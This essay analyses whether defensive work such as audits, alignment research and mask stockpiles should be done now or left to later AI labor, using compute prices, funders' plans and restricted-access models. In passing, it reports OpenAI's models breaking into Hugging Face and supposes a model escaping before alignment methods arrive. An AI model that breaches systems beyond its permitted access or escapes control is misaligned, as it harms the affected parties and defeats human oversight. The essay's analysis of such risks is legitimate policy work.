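Suppose one thorough security audit takes 100 hours on an H100. In mid-October 2026, buyers were paying $2.74 an hour for these chips, although the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the developer's best alternative is to rent out its chips at $2.74 an hour, the price floor for an audit is $274.

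During the critical period, the developer may instead use its chips to improve its own models. If a million extra chip-hours would finish the next model a day sooner, and the company values that day at $30 million, each chip-hour is worth $30. The floor for the same audit is then $3,000. The table adds two cases in which models become ten times as efficient. All the numbers except the rental price are invented.

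| Best other use of the chips | Chip-hours per audit | Value of a chip-hour | Price floor | Audits for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting them out | 100 | $2.74 | $274 | 3.6 million |
| The developer's research | 100 | $30 | $3,000 | 330,000 |
| The same research, after only audits become ten times as efficient | 10 | $30 | $300 | 3.3 million |
| The developer's research, after audits and research both become ten times as efficient | 10 | $300 | $3,000 | 330,000 |

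The last row is the worrying one for a funder because efficiency gains may not lower the price of an audit. They reduce the number of chip-hours an audit needs, but they can also let each chip-hour do more research, which makes chip-hours more valuable to the developer. If the two effects are equal, the price stays the same. It falls only if efficiency improves more for audits than for research, or if extra research becomes less valuable as the developer does more of it.

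A developer with few competitors can charge far more than the floor. It can also charge less if it wants to help, as OpenAI and Anthropic did by giving defenders free credits.

The funder cannot avoid the price floor by renting from a cloud company, since developers rent there too. A developer that values a chip-hour at $30 and can rent one for $2.74 will keep renting until it runs out of money or the price rises. Rental prices are therefore an early sign of how much developers want more compute. But a rise to $30 would take a far worse shortage than the one in the spring of 2026, when H100 rental prices rose by 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Developers would also need enormous amounts of cash, because research on the next model brings in no revenue until they have something to sell.

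### Protecting a fund against rising prices

Cotra suggested that a funder hold investments that gain value when compute becomes more expensive. These could be shares in Nvidia or other public companies that profit from AI.

If the price of compute triples, a fund held entirely in cash can buy only a third as much AI labor as before. Suppose that a $1 billion fund instead puts half of its money in an asset that also triples. It ends up with $500 million in cash and $1.5 billion in the asset, and the total of $2 billion buys two thirds of the original amount. In general,

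labor still affordable = (share in cash + share in asset × growth of asset) ÷ growth of compute price

The asset protects the fund only to the extent that its value rises with the price of compute. The table shows how much of the original labor each fund could buy after the price of compute tripled.

| What happens to the asset | All cash | Half in the asset | All in the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
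| It triples | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| It rises by half | 33% | 42% | 50% |
| It falls by half | 33% | 25% | 17% |

The case in the bottom row could happen because a share price depends on profits expected over many years, while the rent for a chip depends on current demand. A war over Taiwan could make compute scarce and ruin chip companies at the same time. Some shares are also hard to sell. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* points out that many future donors have their wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI and cannot yet turn it into cash.

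The hedge also has a drawback if compute gets cheaper, which might happen if chipmakers build more chips than customers will buy. If the prices of compute and the asset both fell by half, a cash fund could buy twice as much labor as planned, while a fund entirely in the asset could buy only the planned amount. A funder that needs to pay for a minimum amount of work may accept giving up that possible gain in return for protection against higher prices.

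Futures on chip rental would be a more direct hedge than shares. Suppose a funder agrees now on a price of $2.74 an hour for a million chip-hours next year. If the market price triples to $8.22, the contract pays the difference of $5.48 an hour, which covers the whole increase. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that the exchange operator CME planned to offer such contracts for H100 and B200 chips.

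The contracts missed that date because CME did not have regulatory approval, Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In late October, the regulator was still considering more than 100 responses to its request for advice, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. Even if the contracts launch, they will settle in cash and track the rental price of a type of chip rather than the price of a frontier model's work.

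A funder could avoid the price problem by owning chips. Cotra's idea was to rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back for defensive work during the critical period. The leases would have to allow this, since a tenant with a one-year contract could keep the chips for all of a 12-month critical period. Businesses would presumably pay less for chips that the owner could take back at short notice.

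### Why chips are not enough

A funder that owned chips would still need permission to run the best closed models on them. Cotra acknowledged that the funder would have to make deals to get the newest models. Without those deals, it would own a large amount of compute but could run only open-weight models on it.

American spy agencies, which have a much larger budget than any charity, ran into this problem in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the agencies' classified networks lacked. The White House approved a request for $9 billion, which still needed Congress's consent, and redirected $800 million to get some compute sooner.

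Money alone would not have fixed the problem quickly. Classified data centers are physically separate from ordinary ones, and the Grace Blackwell chips need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, so new sites would take time to build. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the National Security Agency, which needed a separate agreement. Meanwhile, the agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos, which could run on older chips, though less efficiently.

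A charity that bought chips today could have the same trouble with hardware in two or three years. It would need to keep replacing its chips or choose models that run on old ones.

Developers also have good reasons not to install a frontier model on a customer's chips, since anyone who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards or payment. OpenAI did let Los Alamos National Laboratory run o3, then one of its best models, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Such a deal is therefore possible, but Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and has security that few charities could match.

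It may be easier to leave the model with its developer. A funder could lease chips to the developer in exchange for AI labor. Anthropic's willingness to rent a data center from a competitor suggests that a developer short of compute would at least consider this. The funder would get a claim on the model's work without having to protect the weights.

The funder would want the contract to guarantee access to the best model the developer uses for its own research, because a right to the "best available model" would be worth little if the developer stopped releasing models. The funder would also want a fixed quantity of work per month and the same priority as the developer's own staff when chips are scarce. A fixed price would help, but it would give the developer a reason to break the contract if the market price rose tenfold.

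No contract would have overridden the government order that shut down Mythos 5 in June. A lawsuit over a broken promise could also outlast the critical period. A funder would therefore be safer if it had agreements with several developers, and some chips of its own to run open-weight models in case all those agreements failed.

### Deciding when to spend the money

A fund that can afford AI labor may still buy it too late. When Cotra gave the interview, a fairly junior employee at Open Philanthropy would usually find a possible grant and convince a manager, who would then convince someone more senior, in a process that could involve two to four layers of people. Nobody would trust a junior employee to commit a billion dollars this way, so Cotra thought the foundation might need a different process for very large purchases of AI labor, though she did not know what it would look like.

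Wiblin imagined he would hesitate for a long time if he were in charge, because an early sign of an intelligence explosion might turn out to be wrong, and the foundation would have spent $10 billion for nothing. Cotra found this entirely plausible.

The decision would be easier if AI had already taken over much of the foundation's own work. Its staff would have seen what AI could do, and the AI team might have the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45. Cotra was more worried that AI would become excellent at safety research and some kinds of manufacturing while still bad at judging grants. The staff would then have to spend billions on AI labor before they had seen it do their own jobs well.

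A funder has some reason to wait, because AI labor may soon be better and cheaper. Suppose the amount a dollar buys doubles every two months, and in any two months there is a 20% chance that developers stop selling their best models. A funder that waits two months can then expect 1.6 times as much labor (2 × 0.8). If the chance is 60%, it can expect only 0.8 times as much, so buying now is better. This calculation leaves out the value of having results sooner, which favors buying earlier. The risk that developers stop selling also probably rises as the leading developer pulls ahead, so the best time to buy may be early in the critical period, when the evidence for a big purchase is still weak.

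In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend during the intelligence explosion. They think a donor who takes advanced AI seriously might multiply an investment by 10 to 100 before spending it. Charities are also hard to expand today because they need to hire people, and AI that could fully replace human workers would remove that need.

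MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which helps donors fund charitable projects, thinks it should be 30% to 50%, partly because other donors are invested in AI too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of all the money in a field. If everybody's investments grow tenfold while they wait, the same donor could have $10 billion in a field that receives $1 trillion a year, which is 1% of the total.

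This argument is strong if a donor's influence depends on its share of the giving, as it might when donors compete for the same few good projects. It is weaker for AI labor, because a thousand audits are just as useful when another donor buys a million different ones, unless there are too few programs left to check. The bigger threat to the donor's buying power is that developers will bid up the price of chips for their own research.

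Manifund's other main argument, which applies even if compute stays cheap, is that new organizations need time to decide what to do, build trust and learn from their mistakes, and that funders need practice at giving away large sums. MacAskill partly shares this concern, worrying that the case for waiting could fail if charities can only learn to grow through a series of real-world steps that AI cannot speed up.

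Cotra described a similar limit in research. Some hard problems need three or four insights, each building on the one before. A hundred AIs working in parallel may find the first insight sooner, but they still have to find the others in order. If each insight took at least three weeks, four would take at least 12 weeks however much the funder spent. Spending ten times as much in the last month of the critical period would therefore not make up for nine lost months.

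### What funders have done since the interview

Coefficient Giving now makes grants much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and the foundation approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

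The boldest version of the plan, spending $10 billion in six months, would require the foundation to commit almost $1.7 billion a month, nearly five times even August's pace.

Staff time is the main limit. The foundation's May recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Spending $10 billion in six months would take 200 grantmakers, each directing $100 million a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 70 full-time AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving.

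Big purchases of AI labor should need fewer decisions per dollar than ordinary grants, because a funder could give a few trusted groups very large compute budgets. One commenter on the recruitment post argued that money was needlessly idle, since he could name five organizations that could use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups fell below the foundation's standard for extra money, while others were waiting for staff to review them. A funder could do those reviews in advance and agree with each group on how much compute it would get once AI reached a certain level.

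Coefficient Giving has moved partly in this direction. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and it has a team planning for powerful AI arriving within a few years. But its update does not mention a reserve of chips, a contract for future access to models or a fund for AI labor.

Other funders are growing too. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $350 million in giving from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. With Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the total is $1.6 billion, though some of the money may be counted twice. If the three funders spent all of it on compute, they would spend about 3% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute that year.

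Some donors give compute directly. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated $108 million in compute to researchers, according to *Nvidia CEO's foundation donated $108M in AI compute* in the newsletter AI Fire. At October's rental price, that would pay for about 4,500 H100s for a year. The gift helps researchers run experiments and open-weight models, but those who need a closed frontier model would still have to get access from its developer.

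### OpenAI's proposal for strategic compute

OpenAI has proposed reserved computing capacity for the US government. Four days after the New York Times story on the spy agencies, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for "strategic compute", a "dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators under government control (Lehane, 2026). He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, and cited Venado as an example of chips that were in place before the model arrived.

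The letter contains little for other defenders. Lehane did not say how much compute the government should reserve, and he did not offer any of OpenAI's own capacity. He mentioned OpenAI's program for approved security professionals but proposed no reserve for them or for charities. OpenAI would also have a commercial interest in a government reserve, because the government would need frontier models to run on it.

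It is unclear how much of the reserve would go to defensive work. Lehane emphasized protecting citizens and critical infrastructure, but the agencies whose shortage prompted the letter also use AI for espionage, such as searching intercepted communications. A government that controls the chips can prioritize spying over securing hospitals.

The comparison with oil has a limit, which Lehane partly acknowledged by noting that there are distinctions. Oil can be stored until somebody needs it, but an hour of computing is lost if nobody uses it, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. A compute reserve must therefore consist of chips that sit idle or do work that their owner can interrupt.

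Keeping chips idle would be too expensive for a charity. Holding 40,000 H100s on standby for a year at October's rental price would cost about $960 million, nearly all of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. That reserve would equal 2.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If the funder rented the chips to businesses until it needed them, the income could cover much of the cost.

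## What the cases imply for defensive work done earlier

A plan to leave defensive work to later AI labor depends on four claims: that enough labor will exist (supply), that its owners will give a substantial share of it to defense (share), that defenders will have permission to use the models (permission), and that defenders can afford them (price). The seven cases provide better tests of some of these claims than of others.

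| Case | Who controlled the AI labor | Who or what competed for it | What defenders got | Which claims failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing shortage, 2026 | Developers and cloud companies | Other customers and developers' own research | The same prices, caps and outages as other customers | Supply was tight, above all for long-context work, and prices rose |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | OpenAI's executives | OpenAI's products and other research | Far less than the promised 20% | Share failed |
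| OpenAI's shift, August 2026 | OpenAI's executives | OpenAI's next models | An undisclosed amount of compute for alignment research, plus monitoring of OpenAI's own models | Share rose after an accident, by an unknown amount |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, later with the US government | Federal agencies and Anthropic's other customers | Access for about 50 organizations, then about 200, with up to $100 million in credits | Permission failed for most defenders; price held for participants |
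| Astra | OpenAI | Mainly the fear of misuse, not a rival user | Restricted use for everyone, fewer refusals for approved users, and up to $1 billion in support | Permission failed for some important work; price held for many approved users |
| AI 2027 (forecast) | The leading AI company | Its own capabilities research | 3% of research compute for alignment | Supply holds; share fails |
| Cotra's plan for a funder | Developers | Developers' own research | No reserve or contract so far | Permission and price remain untested |

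Only the market shortage involved a lack of total supply, and even then buyers as a group got far more AI labor than a year earlier. The outright failures were in defenders' share of AI labor and their permission to use it, both of which depended on decisions by a few executives and officials. Price mattered less than one might expect in the two restricted-access cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI subsidized many of the defenders they approved.

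The 2023 pledge has the widest known gap between what an owner promised and what defenders got. A New Yorker investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, found that the Superalignment team received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with what half a dozen people told Kahn. If the percentage counts chips, the team's share of computing power was probably even smaller, because older chips do less per hour.

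Whenever a developer set aside AI labor for defense, the developer or a government could withdraw it. OpenAI reviewed its Superalignment team's compute every quarter, and nobody outside the company knows how long the August increase lasted. OpenAI and Anthropic can close an approved defender's account, and a government order shut off Mythos 5 for two weeks.

In the market shortage, the broken pledge and AI 2027, defenders lacked AI labor because somebody else had a more profitable or more urgent use for the chips. A large enough surplus of chips could help in cases like these. But Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos and Astra mainly because attackers could use them too, so cheap chips would not have given unapproved defenders permission to use them.

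This evidence is fairly narrow. AI 2027 is a forecast and the funder's plan is a proposal, so only five cases record what owners of AI labor did. All five happened before the critical period, most concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and the outside defenders worked almost entirely on cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence about how a developer would treat a vaccine researcher who asked for a million chip-hours.

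### Correcting the apparent advantage of waiting

Suppose a charity has $1 million for security audits and expects AI labor to be 20 times cheaper in a few years. If it waits, it seems to get work that would cost $20 million today. But the labor may be expensive because it is scarce, the charity may not be allowed to use it, and some of the work may come too late:

advantage of waiting = expected fall in cost ÷ price increase from scarcity × chance of access × share of work done in time

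If scarcity quadruples the price, the advantage falls from 20 to 5. A 50% chance of getting access halves it to 2.5, and if half the work arrives too late, it halves again to 1.25. On average, the charity's $1 million then buys useful work that would cost $1.25 million today. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real project.

The expected fall in cost is how much more work of the same quality a dollar would buy later if AI labor were no scarcer than it is now. Gundlach and colleagues measured price declines of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a fixed score. At that rate, the price of tasks with a fixed standard falls twentyfold in one to two years. A defender who always needs the newest model may be able to buy fewer audits next year than this year, which would make waiting the worse choice even before the other corrections are applied.

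The price increase from scarcity is relative to what the defender would otherwise expect to pay. A fourfold increase would far exceed the 40% rise in H100 rents during the shortage in the spring of 2026, but it is possible during the critical period because a developer will want at least what its chips would earn in its own research. Defenders who can use smaller models should suffer less. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models, which will soon match today's frontier.

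The case with an even chance of access is too pessimistic, because it assumes that a defender who is refused gets nothing, when they can still run an open-weight model. If that model did a fifth as much useful work per dollar, the final advantage would be 1.5 instead of 1.25.

A team inside a developer usually has permission already, so the share of its expected compute that it receives matters more than its chance of access. If OpenAI's team got 1% to 2% of the same total instead of 20%, it had between a twentieth and a tenth of the compute it had planned for. That shortfall would reduce a twentyfold advantage to a factor of between 1 and 2.

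The last factor, lateness, includes the time defenders lose to approval, training and installation, which can use up much of their lead over attackers. A late patch often still helps, since it protects against later attacks, but a late alignment method may be useless if the model it was meant for has already escaped.

At 1.25, waiting still wins slightly. It would break even if the chance of access were 40%, and lose if the chance were lower.

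### Why the factors may move together

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. The same race that leads developers to bid up chip prices may also lead them to keep their best models to themselves, and it may shorten the time left for defense.

Waiting can look better on average if access and timing are linked. At the same fourfold price, a dollar of timely, accessible labor is worth five. Suppose that half of the labor is accessible and half is on time. If these are the same half, because the race goes either well or badly in every respect, the average advantage is 2.5. If defenders get access only after a model is too old to help, the two halves never overlap and the advantage is zero. The figure of 1.25 applies when access and timing are unrelated.

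The zero case is plausible. When OpenAI released Astra in September, a small group of testers got access to its advanced security skills first, and Daybreak Blue users had to wait. A defender whose approval always took as long as attackers needed to catch up would gain no advantage from having access.

The 2.5 case has a different drawback, because a defender who waits gets five times as much work as by acting now half the time, and otherwise gets none. A foundation with many projects might accept that gamble, but a hospital needs its systems to work in every case, so it should do the essential repairs now even if waiting would get more done on average.

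Price and access can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic gave Mythos users credits but limited the number of users, while companies renting out chips in 2026 let prices rise and sold to anybody. An owner of scarce labor has to turn some people away, and if it does so by refusing permission, it may not need to raise the price as much. Applying both a fourfold price and a low chance of access to the same model could therefore count some of the scarcity twice.

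A slower transition would improve several factors at once. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if a clear early warning showed AI was about to go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability within a year, she would want to stretch that transition to 10 years or more. She sees a pause as a matter of degree. By default, almost all AI labor goes into making more and better AI, and society could reduce that share by any amount, down to zero. Each reduction leaves more AI labor for defense and more time to use it, so people who intend to wait for later AI labor have a particular reason to support slowing AI development.

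### Early work that gains or loses value

Scarcity does not make all early defensive work more valuable. It depends on how much the work relies on later AI labor.

| Kind of early work | Example | If defenders get little AI labor later | If they get plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful without further AI progress | Fixing known security flaws | Nothing replaces it, so it becomes more valuable | Later AI could have done it cheaply |
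| Slow for physical or political reasons | Stockpiling protective equipment | Keeps its value | Keeps most of its value, because AI can speed up only part of it |
| Helps defenders use AI labor well | Building tests and datasets; training people to check results | Valuable if they get some labor, worthless if they get none | Very valuable |
| Pays off only with abundant AI labor | Building an app that gives each person detailed infection advice | Loses most of its value | Pays off |

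Fixing a security flaw now protects people whatever happens to AI, and some fixes also reduce the AI labor that defenders will need later. Anthropic says that models like Mythos Preview can do defensive work such as rewriting old software in memory-safe languages, which prevent common errors in how programs use memory. Suppose an old program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, 700 of them memory errors. Rewriting it could remove those 700 without anyone having to find them. A defender with little AI labor in 2028 would then have about 300 left to look for, plus any that the rewrite introduced.

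Preparation is riskier when it depends on abundant AI labor. One example is Forethought's idea of a contact-tracing app that processes detailed information for each user. If the AI behind it costs 10 cents per person per day, serving 50 million people for a year costs $1.8 billion. If scarcity quadruples the price, the annual cost rises to $7.3 billion, and a government might turn the app off in the middle of a pandemic. Most of the money spent designing it would then be wasted. A simpler app that runs on the user's phone would do less but would keep working when AI labor is scarce.

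The designers could protect some of that value by building the app to run at several levels of cost. It might use a simple rule for most people and save detailed analysis for those who have probably been exposed. This version would be less impressive if AI labor turned out to be cheap, but it is a better choice for designers who don't know how much AI labor will be available.

### Work with long lead times

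Work with a long lead time is worth starting early whether or not AI labor will be scarce. Suppose a country needs 4 months to plan a mask factory, 12 to build it and 8 more to fill a warehouse. Abundant AI labor might cut the planning to a few days, but if the country starts on the first day of a 12-month critical period, the factory opens as the period ends and the warehouse is empty. To have a full warehouse when the period begins, the country has to start two years earlier, when planning still takes people 4 months.

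In this example, even free AI labor shortens the 24-month project by only 4 months, so a twentyfold fall in its price would still leave the project at least 20 months long.

Cotra calls stockpiles a prime candidate for work to do now. During the critical period, she says, everyone would have little time left and so would favor tasks with quick results. AI is also likely to be best at tasks where success is quick and easy to recognize. A person can review an AI's factory plan within an hour, so developers can get plenty of feedback for training AI to write good plans. Training AI to manage thousands of people and robots for a year is much harder, because each attempt takes a year. An AI might therefore design an excellent protective device and advise people to make 10 billion of them, but be little help with the manufacturing.

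Robots could eventually speed up construction and production. Cotra thinks robotics is progressing quickly, and that AI better than any human expert at remote work might control enough machinery to make more of itself within a year or two. But the speedup would come after AI had become very capable, so it is a poor reason to delay building a stockpile meant for the critical period.

Stockpiled masks and vaccines expire, so a country that buys them 10 years too early will have to buy them again. Masks are the safer purchase for a country that doesn't know which threat is coming, because a vaccine helps only if it matches the pathogen, while a good mask works against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

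Political and organizational work can be just as slow. A legal minimum for safety compute has to pass a legislature, and enforcing it requires inspectors who understand the research. A hospital has to decide who may approve an AI-written patch before it can install one quickly. Forethought adds that the main obstacle to using a helpful AI tool is sometimes unrelated to AI. Users may need a simpler interface or a provider they trust, and important institutions may need preparation before they can adopt the tool quickly. A defender who has solved these problems in advance can use even a small amount of AI labor as soon as it arrives.

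### Research that later AI could do better

Research that needs no physical inputs is the best candidate for postponing. *Which questions can't we punt?* makes this case for AI strategy, the study of what people should do about the arrival of powerful AI. Researchers have more questions than time, and AI will eventually greatly increase the capacity to answer them. Research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps in the early period before that increase or makes the increase come sooner. The essay imagines the early period ending shortly after research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, perhaps in 5 years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

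The essay therefore recommends assuming that questions about the later stages can wait unless there is a particular reason to answer them now. Decisions about how to divide the resources of space and most laws for living alongside superintelligent agents can wait, but work on dangers from AI weaker than superintelligence and on the weakening of society's checks and balances cannot. It also favors a low-effort first attempt at many questions that seem like they can wait, in case that judgment is wrong.

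The argument is strong for strategy, a field so small that multiplying its labor by 100 would take only a tiny part of the world's AI labor. The argument is weaker if the people who need the answers can't use the models. A developer's leaders might get excellent private advice on how to handle a dangerous model while legislators and the public get much worse advice. The essay counts humanity's total research capacity, but access to it could be very unequal.

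The value of doing defensive work now depends heavily on the chance that AI will do it later anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance that later AI will answer a question so thoroughly that today's research on it makes no difference. Today's research then has a tenth of the expected value it would have if no such AI were coming, whereas at a 50% chance it would have half. If the seven cases persuade a researcher to lower that estimate from 90% to 50%, the expected value of research on the question becomes five times as high.

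Few questions justify 90% confidence that AI help will arrive in time. Even if AI becomes very capable, the answer may be needed sooner than expected, AI may be much better at engineering than at philosophy, or outsiders may be denied access. A researcher who works on one of those few questions anyway should write for the case where the help never comes, because that is when the work will matter.

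### Whether early research adds to AI's work or multiplies it

People who think most safety research should wait often assume that human and AI research add up. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this view with a multiplicative one. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI do it. If AI will do 99% of it, human research today contributes very little.

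On the multiplicative view, human experts become managers who choose problems for AI researchers and judge their answers. Progress depends on both how much AI labor they have and how well they understand the subject. Research that improves their understanding makes all the later AI labor more productive.

Scarcity affects early work differently under the two views. Suppose a human team can either complete 10 units of research now or spend the same time learning to direct AI 10% more effectively.

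| AI research available later, in units | Gain from 10 units of human research now | Gain from directing AI 10% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

Learning to direct AI is worth ten times as much as doing research now if AI contributes 1,000 units of research, but only half as much if it contributes 50. The multiplicative view is therefore a good argument for early work only if defenders expect a fair amount of AI labor later. On the additive view, early research adds 10 units in either case, which is 1% of the total when AI contributes 1,000 units and 17% when it contributes 50.

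One objection to the essay accepts much of the multiplicative view but disagrees about which early work it favors. Researchers can study a particular problem so that they can supervise AI on it later, or they can work on general methods for overseeing AI, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models debate each other. According to the objection, people will soon be limited by their inability to use the most powerful models safely rather than by their own expertise, and better oversight would fix this for every problem at once.

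The essay's defender answered that nobody can measure whether oversight has made a stronger model as safe as a weaker one. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from nearly zero to 99%, and narrowing them would take the kind of basic research that the objector wants to postpone. The objector replied that experts should disagree much less about one tested model in one use, and that a company could ask whether its safety team was equally worried about the two models. This would help a company choose between two plans, but a safety team whose members share a mistaken assumption could be equally calm about both plans and wrong about both.

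Work in 2026 fits the multiplicative view fairly well. Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than people could verify them, and OpenAI's researchers had to step in on many of the longer tasks their agents completed. One commenter on the essay said language models helped him only with questions he could almost answer himself, because otherwise he couldn't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. But this need for expert supervision may shrink as models get better at checking their own work. Research group leaders who expect this to happen within the critical period should be careful about spending years learning to supervise AI.

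The objector would work on oversight, on conceptual and policy problems that AI will be slow to help with, and on problems that a few years of human effort could make easy to hand to AI. Scarcity most strengthens the case for the conceptual and policy problems, because the effort of making a problem easy to hand over is wasted if there is no AI labor to work on it.

### Objections

#### AI labor is scarce today as well

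Defenders who act now also have to pay for AI labor, which can be expensive. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the research firm Gartner had warned that even a 90% fall in inference costs would not make AI cheaper for businesses, because agents use far more tokens per task and providers will probably keep some of the savings. Chipmakers are also cautious about building factories that would lose money if demand fell.

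This correction is fair because only the change in scarcity counts. If scarcity makes today's price twice what it would otherwise be, and will later make it four times as high as it would otherwise be, the relative increase is twofold. The advantage of waiting then falls from 20 to 10 and ends at 2.5 instead of 1.25. Similarly, a defender whom OpenAI won't approve today can't use Astra's advanced skills by starting early.

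The correction matters less for work that people do themselves or with models anyone can use. Scarcity may also get worse. In 2026, defenders competed for chips mostly with other customers, who had limited budgets. During the critical period, defenders would compete with developers' own research, and a developer that expects its next model to be extremely valuable may give little weight to what customers would pay.

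#### Early work may become obsolete

The philosopher Toby Ord describes people as nearsighted about time. Someone might spend ten years trying to make AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have produced the same results. They couldn't have known this in advance, but they would have achieved more by working later, with a better idea of what was needed.

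If early work has an even chance of becoming obsolete before anyone needs it, its expected value halves and the advantage of waiting doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5. For work that depends closely on today's models, the risk of obsolescence can outweigh the entire effect of scarcity.

Defenders can reduce the risk by choosing work that lasts. Forethought suggests collecting good datasets, which later models can still use, rather than building software around one model's weaknesses. It also suggests aiming for results in the near future, which is easier to predict. Work that will soon be obsolete can still be worth doing if it helps at the right moment. If ordinary market demand would produce a pathogen-screening tool in 2029, a charity that pays for a crude version in 2027 gains only two years, but the danger could be greatest in those years. Even a small acceleration can mean that a defense exists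 before the threat it is meant for.

#### Some defense is profitable

Some defenders can outbid other users of AI labor, so they don't need charity or a quota. A large bank that could lose $50 million in a break-in will pay $3,000 for an audit that reduces the chance by even one in a thousand, since that saves it $50,000 on average.

Developers have strong reasons to fund some kinds of safety work. In September, Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would determine OpenAI's pace from then on. If he is right, alignment research will make new products possible, and a profit-seeking company will want to assign more AI labor to it. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. But Altman was speaking a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and he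 was under pressure to sound careful. A company might also do only enough alignment research to make its next model usable, which could leave dangers that appear later.

This objection is strongest where the buyer would suffer most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 small businesses rely on a free program, and a flaw in it could cost each of them $10,000. A $3,000 audit has a 1% chance of finding and preventing the problem. The audit is worth $100,000 to the businesses as a group but only $100 to each, so none of them would pay for it alone. Pandemic preparation has the same problem on a much larger scale. A charity should therefore leave the bank's security to the bank and spend its early money on auditing the free program and on masks for a pandemic.

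#### A claim on later labor may be worth more than work done now

Defenders can also spend time and money now to improve their chances of getting AI labor later. Suppose a funder has set aside $20 million for AI labor during the critical period. After the corrections for price and lateness, each dollar buys $2.50 worth of work at today's prices if the funder has access. With an even chance of access, the fund is worth $25 million of today's work on average. If contracts, security upgrades and early approval raised the chance to 80%, it would be worth $40 million. The funder should be willing to give up as much as $15 million of today's work for that improvement, which might cost far less.

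So this objection is often right, especially for a defender with large savings. Some steps are nearly free. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply to one of the developers' security programs today and find out which login protections or documents are missing while there is still time to get them. Securing larger amounts of compute may get more expensive if the leading developers use a much larger share of the world's supply, which Epoch AI thinks is possible. A foundation will find it easier to negotiate for chips while many other companies still own them.

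A claim's value depends on whether the owner is willing and legally able to honor it. OpenAI's 2023 promise was a kind of claim, and the team that relied on it got little. Hedges against higher chip prices don't help someone who lacks permission to use the model. A defender should therefore be slow to give up a repair that works now for a promise about 2028, unless the promise specifies a quantity and a date and someone has the power to enforce it.

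Claims on AI labor also don't create more of it. If a developer can serve only 100 defenders at full speed and a charity secures a place for a clinic, another defender may lose one. The White House reportedly opposed wider access to Mythos partly to protect the government's own use, even though some of the companies this would have excluded ran critical systems. Early repairs take no AI labor from other defenders during the critical period. If engineers fix a hospital's software in 2027, the AI labor that would have audited it in 2028 can go to a water utility.
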